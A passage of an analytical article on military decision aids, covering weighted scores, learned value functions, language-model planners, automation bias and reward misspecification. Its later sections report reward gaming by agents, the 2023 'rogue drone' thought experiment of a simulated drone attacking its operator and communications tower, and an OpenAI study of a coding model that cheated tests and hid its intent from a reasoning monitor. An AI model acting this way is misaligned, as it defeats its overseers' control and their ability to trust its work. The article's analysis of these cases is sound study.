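The Dupuy Institute, which has an interest in the matter because it continues Dupuy's work, points out that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power. This estimate is the first step in developing a course of action, and doctrine deliberately leaves it to judgement. That is a problem for advocates of hand-written values, because readers can see where the weights in a weighted sum came from, but the scores may rest on opinions that nobody wrote down. Schropfer concedes that the inputs to a decision matrix are largely subjective.

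### One model under six sets of weights

A master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School shows how much the weights can matter. Wang (1994), in *Development and Implementation of Air Module Algorithms for the Future Theater Level*, built a model that chooses one of three destinations and a route to it. The model gives each destination a combined score, and the lowest score wins:

score = w₁·distance + w₂·danger + w₃·(1 − priority)

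Wang divided each factor by its largest value, so that all three had a maximum of 1, and ran the model with six sets of weights. He also reduced the estimated reach of the threats along the way, in steps from 0 to 100 per cent. In the harder of his two layouts, the farthest destination has the highest priority. The table shows which destination the model chose.

| Weights (distance / danger / priority) | Threats at full reach | Reach cut by 40% | Reach cut to zero |
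|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | Near | Near | Near |
| 0 / 1 / 0 | Middle or far | Middle or far | Any |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | Far | Middle or far | Far |
| 0.50 / 0.25 / 0.25 | Middle | Middle | Near |
| 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | Far | Far | Far |
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.50 | Far | Far | Far |

With the threats at full reach, doubling the weight on distance changes the choice of destination, while doubling the weight on danger or priority does not. With equal weights and the threats' reach cut by 40 per cent, the middle and far destinations score within 0.01 of each other, which Wang treats as a tie. A staff could therefore focus its debate on the weight for distance and leave the other two roughly where they are.

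Priority dominated some of the model's results because the priority scores were far apart. Wang advised users to consider the size of these gaps and expect to experiment with the weights. Once users adjust the weights until the output looks right, it is hard to argue that the weights express what the commander originally wanted.

Dividing by the largest value causes the problem that Parnell and Trainor describe. If two routes have lengths of 4 and 5, their distance scores are 0.8 and 1.0. Adding a destination 10 units away lowers those scores to 0.4 and 0.5. This halves the gap between them, so distance counts half as much in choosing between the two routes, even though its weight hasn't changed.

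The danger score is also flawed. For each square on the map, Wang adds up the probabilities of loss from every threat. He lists the sum as a probability, yet some squares score above 3, and a probability cannot exceed 1. For example, two independent threats that each have a 0.6 probability of causing a loss add up to 1.2, when the true chance of loss is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Anyone who reads the formula can find this error and fix it in one line, whereas a similar error in a neural network would be spread across thousands of weights.

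### Where a sum of scores breaks down

The most serious difficulty is that some assets matter only in combination. Suppose a casualty site is so dangerous that a helicopter can go only with an escort. Each is worth 0 there alone, and together they are worth 10. A formula that adds a fixed value for each asset can't reproduce these numbers, because if the two values add up to 10, at least one asset that is useless alone gets a score of 5 or more. The jammers and strike aircraft in the RAND missions raise the same problem.

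Staff can score a pair of assets together by hand, as defenders of hand-written values would suggest, but ten assets form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the staff must identify the ones that matter. Vasankari and Virtanen observe that formulating the tactical insight needed to position units well is not trivial. A learning program can discover a useful combination that no expert listed, if the simulator models it.

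Danielson (2023) writes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that assigning meaningful weights remains one of the central challenges of multi-criteria decision analysis, and that decision-makers often struggle to state exact trade-offs, especially when they are uncertain or face many criteria. Surrogate weight methods try to ease the task by calculating the weights from only a ranking of the criteria by importance.

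Suppose the commander will say only that success matters more than safety. One standard formula, rank-sum, turns this into weights of two thirds and one third, and plans A and B tie. Another, rank-order centroid, gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and A wins by 0.775 to 0.725. The result depends on which formula is used, and the commander may never have heard of either. It is better to tell the commander that the plans break even when a point of success is worth two points of safety, and ask whether it is worth more or less than that. If the commander is sure it is worth more, A wins whatever the exact weight.

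Experts may be sure of their weights and still disagree. If one officer gives success a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.5, the first prefers plan A and the second prefers plan B. Averaging their weights to 0.65 narrowly favors plan B and hides the disagreement. The commander would do better to see both weights and choose.

Hand-written formulas also go out of date. Wang expected that users might need to change his weights during a run, and Scholl and colleagues note that an operations research solution is meant only for a static problem. Advocates reply that a person can edit a formula at once, whereas a network may need retraining. However, somebody must first notice that the old number is wrong.

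Suppose urgent calls fall from three periods in ten to one in ten, while routine calls stay at three in ten. A ready helicopter in the last period is now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6, so the dispatcher should fly to a routine call worth 2 even with two periods left. If the formula still values the helicopter at 4, patients will wait needlessly until someone counts the calls and updates the formula.

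## The case for combining the two and leaving the choice to people

In the dispatcher's problem, the rewards of 10 for an urgent call and 2 for a routine one reflect the commander's priorities. The value of a ready helicopter follows from those rewards and from how often calls come in, so it fell from 3.6 to 1.6 when urgent calls became rarer. Advocates of a combined approach want people to set the rewards and a program to keep the value up to date. The dispatcher then receives the value as advice and can overrule it.

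In larger problems there is more to divide up, and researchers have drawn the line between people and program in different places.

### Features chosen by people

The simplest combination keeps the weighted sum but lets a program find the weights. It is a common form of approximate dynamic programming (ADP), the operations-research name for estimating value functions that are too large to compute exactly. An expert lists the features f of a situation that ought to matter, such as how many helicopters are ready, and the program estimates

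V(s) ≈ θ₁·f₁(s) + θ₂·f₂(s) + …

After each simulated step, the learning algorithm corrects the weights θ with the same update it would use for a neural network. The gradient for each weight is the value of its feature.

Suppose the evacuation mission has three periods, and a flight still takes up the period in which it starts and the next one. Working backwards gives a ready helicopter a value of 3.6 with one period left, 5.52 with two and 7.97 with three. An expert proposes a single feature, the number of periods left. A least-squares fit to the three values gives a weight of 2.75 per period, which produces estimates of 2.75, 5.51 and 8.26.

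With two periods left, the estimates still favour holding the helicopter when a routine call comes in, at 2.75 against 2 for flying. With three left, they lead to the wrong choice. Flying earns 2 and leaves the helicopter ready for the last period, for a true total of 5.6 against 5.52 for holding. The estimates are 4.75 for flying and 5.51 for holding, so the dispatcher would hold. Each such mistake loses only 0.08, and in return the commander gets a value function with one number in it.

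A program can learn weights only for the features it is given. For the dangerous site that needs both a helicopter and an escort, an expert can add a feature that equals 1 only when both are ready, and the program can then learn its weight of 10. The expert still has to recognize that the helicopter and escort matter together, but doesn't have to guess the weight.

Military analysts have used ADP for decades. A review by Rempel and Cai, which Vasankari and Virtanen summarise, lists seventeen articles from 1995 to 2021, on subjects from missile defence to airlift. In the article closest to planning support, ADP found the best solution in more than 84 per cent of trials, though in a simple scenario with sixteen locations.

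### One map from several critics

Vasankari and Virtanen, of Finland's National Defence University, let a network find its own features and let people control the scenarios instead. They train actors and critics as usual but treat the critic as the main product, using it to judge where to place units in coastal waters. As far as they know, nobody had tried this before.

The method begins with several plausible scenarios, such as a landing, an air raid and an encounter between ships. A program trains actors and a critic in each one, preferably several times because chance affects the result, and stores the critic. The decision-maker then weights the critics equally or gives more weight to one whose scenario worries the commander. The program multiplies each critic's parameters by its weight and adds the results to form one global critic. Vasankari and Virtanen borrowed this step from federated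 learning, in which separately trained copies of a network contribute to a shared one.

Finally, the program draws random positions for all the units and uses the global critic to estimate the value of the whole arrangement. It adds an equal share of this value to the square under each unit. After many draws, the totals form a map.

They tried the method on a grid of 100 by 100 squares resembling the Baltic Sea. The first map used 5,000 draws and, for simplicity, showed only the highest total in each four-by-four block. At least three areas stood out. For a second map, they made 100,000 draws, keeping three units within a set distance of their original positions and turning each unit's radar on or off at random. They recorded the highest values found for combinations of positions, and the best ones lay mostly in the north.

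Each square's score on the first map is a total, so it depends on how often a unit happened to land there. If each draw placed three units, 5,000 draws would make 15,000 placements on 10,000 squares, or 1.5 per square. By chance, about a fifth of the squares would get none and another fifth three or more. Because the map shows the highest total in each block, it favours squares that happened to get more placements. Dividing each total by the number of placements would remove most of this effect.

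The second map avoids that problem, but a square can score well on it because of a single good combination. Vasankari and Virtanen acknowledge this and suggest re-examining the best areas together. They also warn that positions next to a high-scoring one may be much worse.

Values were used instead of the actors' policies for several reasons. Doctrine requires a person to decide, and learned tactics can depart far from known principles for no visible reason. A critic can score positions that the staff proposes, whereas a policy offers only its own plan. Policies are also hard to combine. If one would pass an island on the left and another on the right, the average course runs into the island. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, makes a similar objection to averaging the directions from several models.

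### What an average of critics means

Averaging values makes sense in a simple case. Suppose a routine call comes in with two periods left, and the dispatcher doesn't know whether the enemy is active or quiet. Holding is worth 3.6 if the enemy is active and 1.6 if it is quiet. If the two are equally likely, holding is worth 2.6 and the routine call should wait. The dispatcher should fly only if the chance of a quiet enemy is above 80 per cent, because only then is holding worth less than 2.

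This average is a true expected value because the dispatcher would act the same way in both cases, accepting any call in the last period. Critics from different scenarios don't share a policy. The landing critic estimates the outcome if the units go on to fight as the actors trained for the landing would, and the air-raid critic estimates it under a different policy. Their average is right only if the force recognises the scenario as soon as it is in position and then follows the matching policy.

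Vasankari and Virtanen propose using the critic to assess plans that depart from the learned policy. The critic can score the starting position of such a plan, but only as if the trained actors took over from there. A commander who intends to fight differently from them therefore gets less help from the map than it appears to offer.

As with weights on criteria, the effect of these weights also depends on scale, so a scenario with larger rewards counts for more.

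There is a further problem in the merging step, because averaging the parameters of networks is different from averaging their estimates. Take a tiny network that values a position by x, its distance east of a channel, with negative numbers for positions to the west:

v(x) = max(0, a·x) + max(0, b·x)

With a = 1 and b = −1, a position 3 kilometres from the channel on either side has a value of 3. With a = −1 and b = 1, every position has the same value as before. Averaging the parameters of these two critics gives a = 0 and b = 0, so the merged critic returns 0 everywhere. Averaging their estimates for the position above would correctly give 3.

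Real networks contain many interchangeable parts of this kind, so critics trained separately can give nearly the same estimates and still merge badly. Federated learning usually reduces the problem by starting all the copies from the same parameters and merging them repeatedly during training. Vasankari and Virtanen merge once, at the end, and their algorithm doesn't require the critics to start from the same parameters. Keeping the critics separate and averaging their estimates would be safer, but with five critics the second map would then take 500,000 estimates instead of 100,000.

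The published maps can't show how much harm the merging did. Vasankari and Virtanen don't report how many critics they merged or what weights they used, and they didn't compare the method with a baseline. They plan to test it in a military exercise, where decision-makers can judge whether it helps their planning.

Black trained a separate value network for each of eight behaviours, four scripted and four learned, in Atlatl, a simple wargame played on a hexagonal grid. Each network predicts the final score if one side follows that behaviour to the end against a fixed scripted opponent. Whenever a unit has to act, the program chooses the behaviour with the highest prediction. Over 100,000 games, this method averaged 130.5 points, compared with 80.3 for the best single behaviour. Two of the learned behaviours had negative average scores on their own, yet adding them raised the method's average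 from 125.5 to 130.5.

These predictions also assume that one behaviour will continue, which is false if the program switches. If they were otherwise exact, switching would still do at least as well as the best of them, because the program could always keep its current behaviour. But Black's predictions were off by 65 to 80 points on average, so the program must sometimes have chosen a behaviour only because its network's prediction for it was too high.

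### A learned manager over scripted units

*A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) divided the work by level of command. People wrote the rules for how each unit moves and fights, and a program learned where to send the units. The study used an Atlatl board of 10 by 10 hexagons, with six or nine units on each side and one or two cities to hold.

Each learned manager directs three units and sends them to one of 49 overlapping areas. The units move there by script, attacking any enemy within range. Once inside, they follow a fuller set of rules that accounts for the balance of forces. The manager chooses again only when all its surviving units have arrived. It is a deep Q-network, so it learns a value for each area it could choose. Because the scripts never change, the manager's assumption about how its units will behave is correct.

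The arrangement makes learning much easier. The manager makes fewer decisions, works from a compressed view of the board, and receives its reward after each group of moves, which helps it learn which decisions are good. Black and Darken trained five sets of managers, each set for 10 million steps on its own ten random scenarios. They compared the results with scripts alone and with a program that learned to control every unit directly. The table gives average scores over 100,000 games against a scripted opponent.

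| Set of scenarios | Scripts alone | Learning alone | Learned manager, scripted units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 |
| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1051.1 | 493.1 |
| Published mean | −0.9 | −603.4 | 490.0 |

The combination won in every set, though only narrowly in the fourth. The published mean for scripts alone appears to be wrong, since the five scores listed above it average 44.8, but the combination's lead is large with either figure.

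The more serious limitation is that Black and Darken tested each manager on the same ten scenarios it had trained on. Playing 100,000 games gives a very precise average for those ten, but it doesn't show how well the manager would do in a new scenario. Black had already reported that he could not train a manager to beat the script when scenarios never repeated. His larger hierarchy, with commanders above the managers, did not beat the scripted baseline either. A planner might still use the method by training a manager on the specific mission, if there is time before it starts.

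### Starting from the leader's plan

Time is the main constraint in *AGAMOTTO*, the US Army project for small units, which allows six hours to produce a plan. Plain reinforcement learning finished within that limit, but in most tests the simulated squad never destroyed the enemy as ordered. The paper therefore proposes starting from the draft plan the leader already has, and describes two ways of learning from it.

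Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to tell the leader's actions from the program's. This network estimates the probability D that an action came from the leader's plan, and the program earns a reward of −log(1 − D). An action earns 2.3 if D is 0.9 and 0.7 if D is 0.5. The reward doesn't depend on the mission's outcome, so the program can learn to copy the leader's mistakes. Any values it learned would measure how closely its actions resemble the leader's plan.

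Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) learning also starts from the plan but still uses the mission's rewards. A critic estimates the advantage A of each recorded action, and training weights the action by exp(A/λ), where λ (lambda) controls how strongly the weights favor good actions. When the actor in the evacuation example flew half of the routine patients, holding had an advantage of 0.8 and flying −0.8. With λ at 1, the weights are 2.2 and 0.45, so the program would imitate holding about five times as strongly as flying. A poor move in the leader's plan would also get a lower weight.

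*AGAMOTTO* describes both methods as "currently untested" for this purpose. One draft plan also gives the program little to learn from, because it covers a single version of events and doesn't show what to do if the enemy is somewhere else. If the program returns a plan close to the leader's draft, the draft may have been good, or the program may not have searched far beyond it.

Learning from one human example has worked elsewhere, but slowly. Waytowich and colleagues built a training curriculum from a single demonstration of a simulated river crossing. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) reports that the training took 112,000 simulated battles.

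### Language models that draft plans

Most of the systems that armed forces have publicised in 2025 and 2026 instead use a language model, trained to continue text, to draft the plan, and people or a simulation to judge it. In COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, the model receives the mission, excerpts from doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of units, and within seconds returns a plan with one order for each unit. A person comments on the draft, the model revises it, and a modified version of the video game StarCraft II simulates the plan.

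People set the point values used for scoring. A side gains 10 points for each unit that advances over a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and loses 10 for each of its own units lost. Goecks and Waytowich only prompted the model, GPT-4 Turbo, so nothing in the system learned a value function.

Goecks and Waytowich tested each version with five plans, simulating each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert on average, and even the text-only version without human comments beat the reinforcement-learning agents. But the plans lost more friendly units than the expert or those agents did. They think this may be because each unit in the plans followed a single order throughout, while the expert and the agents could keep reacting.

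Every plan received the same two comments, which named particular enemy units to attack. The improvement after feedback therefore partly measures the value of two good hints about this scenario. The enemy was also simple, with units that held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol.

By July 2026, the system was part of a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. An Army release on DVIDS, the US military's media service, presents it as a way to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no measurements. *AGAMOTTO* describes Thunderforge, a project for senior commanders and large staffs, as supporting theatre-level planning with language models and battle-management software.

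The US Air Force has published figures for its DASH experiments, a series of wargames held in 2025 to test software from industry. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour. In one test against American, Canadian and British personnel, the software made recommendations 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. The personnel took 19 minutes on average, and 48 per cent of their recommendations met the same standard.

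All these numbers come from the Air Force, which ran the experiments, and Collins took several of them from other news reports. She doesn't say who judged whether a solution was viable. Viability is also a minimal standard for choosing between plans. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems average 300 per problem, far more than a commander can read, so the software's ranking largely determines which ones anyone considers. Ranking requires a score, and the published account leaves open whether people wrote it or a program learned it.

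| Approach | Does it learn a value function? |
|---|---|
| ADP with chosen features | Yes, within the features people list |
| Aggregated critics | Yes, one for each scenario |
| Separate score predictors | Yes, one for each behaviour |
| Learned manager, scripted units | Yes, for the choice of area |
| GAIL from a leader's plan | Not for mission success; untested |
| AWAC from a leader's plan | Yes, but untested |
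| COA-GPT | No |
| Thunderforge | None described |
| DASH software | Not published |

### Whether people question the advice

Leaving the choice to people protects against bad advice only if they sometimes reject it. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily *automation bias*. A related effect, *anchoring*, occurs when the first proposal limits what people consider afterwards.

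Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe both in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team could use Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran on the language model GPT-4o. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed, the players asked it for a solution. The plan looked sound, and the team noticed only thirty minutes into play that it ignored limits on resources. Even then, one member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

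In another exercise that month, students drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final policy was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. But they did not consider Taiwan, which appeared in neither the scenario nor the machine's output. People may be better at rejecting a proposal they dislike than at noticing what it leaves out.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Two exercises can't show how often people miss a machine's errors, or whether they would have planned better without it. Participants in DASH reported more confidence in the software afterwards, but the Air Force figures don't show whether they got better at spotting its mistakes. Both cases also involved tools that draft plans. A map of values might be easier to question, because officers can compare it with their own judgment of the ground, or harder, because its numbers come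 without reasons.

Questioning a machine's plans can also do harm, because reviewers sometimes reject good ones. Suppose that 90 of a machine's 100 plans are good, and a reviewer rejects half of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones. The reviewer stops five bad plans but discards nine good ones. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much damage a bad plan does and how good the staff's replacement plans are.

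Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they consult the machine, and that training expose them to its failures. The methods in *AGAMOTTO* would enforce the first recommendation, since the leader has to draft a plan before the program can learn from it. However, leaders who get back a higher-scoring version of their own plan may be even less inclined to question it.

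## Does the reward say what the commander wants?

A program can learn values by itself, but people have to write the reward it learns from. In the evacuation example, somebody chose 10 for an urgent call and 2 for a routine one, and the advice to hold the helicopter depends on both numbers. Suppose a routine call is worth r instead of 2. A ready helicopter in the last period is then worth 3 + 0.3r, so with two periods left the dispatcher should fly to a routine call if r is larger than 3 + 0.3r, which is true when r is above 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.29. If the staff writes 5 when the commander would have said 4, the program will advise flying when the commander would want the helicopter held. More training can't correct this, because the reward is the program's only information about what the commander wants.

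Researchers call this mismatch *reward misspecification*. Scholl and colleagues want the US Air Force to train AI specialists who also understand mission planning. Specialists without that knowledge may not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so can't write a reward that discourages it. Even people who understand mission planning can find it hard to predict how a few small rewards will add up over thousands of steps.

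### A squad in a simulated village

*AGAMOTTO* gives enough detail to check a reward line by line. Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute ordered a simulated squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad of similar size. The setting was a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin. The learning method was soft actor-critic, which gives the actor a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Corbett used these rewards:

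| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (run ends in success) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (run ends in failure) | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Run reaches the limit of 5,000 steps | 0 |

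He trained the squad in five ways on a desktop computer, each taking two and a half to four hours. The baseline included a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations. The other four each changed one thing about the baseline, and the last removed the rewards for individual kills and losses.

| Variant | Average reward | Enemy killed per run | Friendly losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
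| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No rewards for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A staff that ranked these policies by reward would pick the one that scored 8.66, which never killed an enemy soldier. The only variant that killed anyone earned about a quarter of the baseline's reward. It could not earn rewards for individual kills, but if the last two columns count soldiers, restoring those rewards would add only 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20.

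With no kills, the only positive reward in the first table is for getting closer to the enemy. A squad that takes one step towards the enemy and one step back earns 0.002 − 0.0008 = 0.0012, but repeating this for 5,000 steps, with a decision at every step, earns only 3.0. Moving closer at every step would earn 10, and an average of 7.75 requires moving closer in about 84 per cent of decisions. A squad might manage that without reaching the enemy, because the reward doesn't depend on the length of the move. Five short moves forward for every long move back would earn about 7.67 over a full run.

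*AGAMOTTO* doesn't report whether any squad moved like this, and the averages are hard to reconcile with the reward table. The text also mentions a small penalty at every step, which is missing from the table and would make high totals even harder to reach. Corbett's own explanation is that training settled too early on a local optimum, a policy that beats similar ones but is worse than a plan a leader might draw up by hand.

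Besides poor exploration, the reward may have contributed by making the local optimum attractive. Killing all ten enemy soldiers without loss earns 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5, plus whatever the squad collected on the way. A squad that keeps approaching for the whole run can earn up to 10 without firing a shot. The discount factor of 0.99 also shrinks the value of a distant victory. At 1,000 steps before the end, the 9.5 for a perfect victory is worth about 0.0004, a fifth of the reward for a single step closer.

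The first table also sets how friendly casualties weigh against enemy ones. Losing nine friendly soldiers subtracts 4.5, and killing ten enemy soldiers adds 4.5. Destroying the enemy squad adds another 5, so a victory that leaves one friendly survivor scores 5, while a run in which nobody dies scores nothing apart from the rewards for movement. A commander might accept nine deaths for a vital objective but not for a minor one, yet the reward is the same for both. One friendly death also cancels the reward for exactly 250 steps towards the enemy, which was probably unintended.

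### Rewards for progress

The reward for getting closer is an example of *reward shaping*, in which designers add small rewards for progress because the main reward comes too rarely to learn from. Shaping went wrong in a similar way long before *AGAMOTTO*. Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal, in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. The bicycle now gains 2 points when it moves forward and loses 1 when it moves back, so if it can go back and forth forever, it earns more that way than by reaching the goal.

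Randløv and Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes, had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that gets so much reward for touching the ball that scoring no longer matters.

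*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a Leiden dissertation on simulated air combat, describes a reward with a similar risk. An agent earned up to 0.1 at every time step for altitude, to keep it from crashing, and 5 for each of the five hits needed to destroy its opponent. An agent can therefore earn as much from 250 steps at maximum altitude as from winning, and if it wins early, it may lose later altitude rewards.

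Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that can't create these loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher closer to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.99, a far position has potential 0 and a near one has potential 1. Moving in earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Moving back out earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns a total of zero.

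The same cancellation happens on any route. Each potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. All plans begin in the same state, so if the designer sets the potential of final states to zero, the extra rewards change every plan's total by the same amount.

To prove that the best policy stays the same, Ng and colleagues subtracted Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for action values. The result is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with

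Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state, not the action, so the best action in each state stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of extra reward guarantees this for every problem.

The critic learns shaped values, which equal the true values minus Φ(s). If a staff uses a potential of 3 for a ready helicopter in the last period, the critic will learn 0.6 instead of 3.6. This doesn't matter if the staff only wants the policy, but anyone who uses the critic to compare situations has to add the potential back first. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the true value function, which would make every shaped value zero and learning easy, but the raw critic would then rate every situation the same.

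That also suggests using hand-written values as a starting point for training. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that instead uses the potential as its initial action values. Training can therefore start from an experienced dispatcher's estimate of 4 for a ready helicopter and correct it towards 3.6. An error in the estimate doesn't change which policy is best.

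In *AGAMOTTO*, a potential based on distance would remove the net reward gained by going back and forth, including by mixing short and long steps. It would not change how the reward weighs casualties against each other because, by the theorem, adding a potential preserves the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward contains mistakes. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

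Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out that the original 1999 proof also covers only one learner, and they extend the result to games in which several players learn. If the enemy follows a fixed script, it counts as part of the environment and the original proof is enough.

Designers often use simpler bonuses without the guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robots trained by reinforcement learning have used such bonuses. Turning advice such as "avoid sudden turns" into a number for each state takes some work, while a direct penalty is easy to write. Military designers can also use these bonuses if they check what their agents learned, but checking is harder for a staff with six hours to plan.

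### The "rogue drone" of 2023

A widely shared story about a badly written military reward describes a test that nobody ran. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* (2023) recounts his description of a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, with a human operator giving final approval. When the operator refused, the drone attacked the operator. After its trainers took points away for that, it attacked the communications tower instead.

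Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still called the outcome plausible. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident had happened as first described.

The reasoning behind the thought experiment is sound, but it depends on what the simulator allows. Suppose a program earns 1 point per target and the operator refuses three requests in ten. Over 100 targets, it loses 30 points to refusals. A 10-point penalty for interfering with the operator would be too small to deter it, and a larger penalty would not deter it from blocking the order in other ways. But a program can learn such behaviour only if the simulator models the operator and the tower as things the program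 can damage, and lets the program keep scoring afterwards. The War Zone asked why the designers would merely deduct points for an attack on friendly forces when they could have made such an attack impossible.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a language model on coding tasks with a reward for passing tests. The model learned to exploit this reward with tricks such as making the program quit before the tests could fail. A second model could often catch this by reading the first one's written reasoning. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. As in Hamilton's story, the penalty addressed one visible symptom and left the underlying reward as easy to exploit as before.

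### Rewarding only the result, and setting limits

Many of these loopholes come from rewards for progress, so some designers reward only the outcome. Toubman first gave his air-combat agents 1 for winning and 0 for anything else. Winning is what the commander wants, and no agent can win just by circling. But an untrained agent hardly ever wins. If it wins by luck once in 10,000 runs, it will need 10,000 runs on average to get its first reward. Chance also affects who wins, so a learner may abandon a good decision that failed and repeat a poor one that succeeded until many more runs correct the mistake.

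A pure win-or-lose reward also ignores the cost of winning. A victory with nine friendly deaths scores the same as one with none.

Designers can include safety and efficiency in the reward with weights too small to outweigh the result. Toubman describes a score by Yao and colleagues that gives a weight of 0.7 to the outcome, 0.2 to the share of time spent in safety and 0.1 to the share of missiles that hit. A draw counts as a third of a win. A win therefore scores at least 0.7 and a draw at most 0.7 ÷ 3 + 0.3 = 0.53, so a draw can never score higher than a win. The rewards for approaching in *AGAMOTTO* have no such cap. But a commander who would rather accept a draw than risk the aircraft would reject such a cap, because it puts winning ahead of safety.

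Toubman objected more specifically that the safety term penalises an aircraft for temporarily putting itself in danger so that its partner can succeed, even when this is the better plan for the pair.

A learning program can also work under constraints like those in operations research, for example that average friendly losses stay below 0.5 per run. A common method subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each loss and raises λ while average losses exceed the limit. This still produces an exchange rate between losses and the rest of the reward, but the rate follows from a limit that the commander understands.

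But an average loss of 0.5 soldiers per run may mean that one soldier is lost in every second run or that a squad of ten is lost in every twentieth. A commander who cares about the difference also has to limit the probability of a disaster. Some actions can be removed from the list the program chooses from, as the War Zone's question about the drone implied. People still have to think of the limit first, and the simulator has to represent whatever the limit protects.

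### Learning the reward from people

If people struggle to write down what they want, a program can try to infer it from what they do. This method, called *inverse reinforcement learning*, takes examples of expert behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be best.

Suppose a program observes an experienced dispatcher who holds the helicopter whenever a routine call comes in with two periods left. If an urgent call is worth 10, this shows only that a routine call is worth between 0 and 4.29. Now suppose the probability of an urgent call falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the same dispatcher starts to fly to routine calls. Flying is better in that case only if r, the value of a routine call, is greater than 1 + 0.3r, so r must be more than about 1.43. Together, the two observations place the value of a routine call between 1.43 and 4.29.

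*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2022, studies this ambiguity in general. It extends the 1999 theorem by working out which changes to a reward leave the best policies unchanged, and explains why data from several tasks can narrow the range of possible rewards. Demonstrations of perfect behaviour can't distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it, because both lead to the same actions.

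The remaining ambiguity affects values more than actions. Within the range above, a ready helicopter in the last period can be worth anything from 3.43 to 4.29. The program will choose the same action as the dispatcher in both situations, but it may give the wrong advice in a third. The method also assumes that the expert acts well. If the dispatcher always sends the closest helicopter out of habit, the learned reward may favor short flights, whether or not the commander wants them.

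*Preference learning* asks people to compare outcomes instead. Officers see two simulated runs, A and B, and say which they prefer. The program then fits a reward R to their answers, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If officers prefer A in 75 per cent of comparisons, the formula puts A's reward 1.1 above B's. The method is useful for outcomes that people recognise more easily than they can describe, and unlike swing weighting, it does not require officers to give weights. But 75 per cent can also mean that three officers always choose A and a fourth always chooses B. The fitted reward hides this disagreement, as averaged weights do. Officers can also judge only the runs they see, and a program that finds a loophole late in training will produce runs that nobody has compared.

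Toubman describes a third method, *inverse reward design*, which treats the written reward as evidence of what its designers wanted in the setting they wrote it for. In an unfamiliar setting, the program's uncertainty about the reward grows and it acts more cautiously, as a self-driving car might slow down. Suppose the staff wrote the evacuation rewards with only soldiers in mind, and a call comes in for injured civilians. The program could treat the reward for that call as unknown and refer the call to the dispatcher. Caution is harder to define when the dispatcher can't be reached, because a helicopter that waits also leaves someone without help.

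### Lives and legal duties

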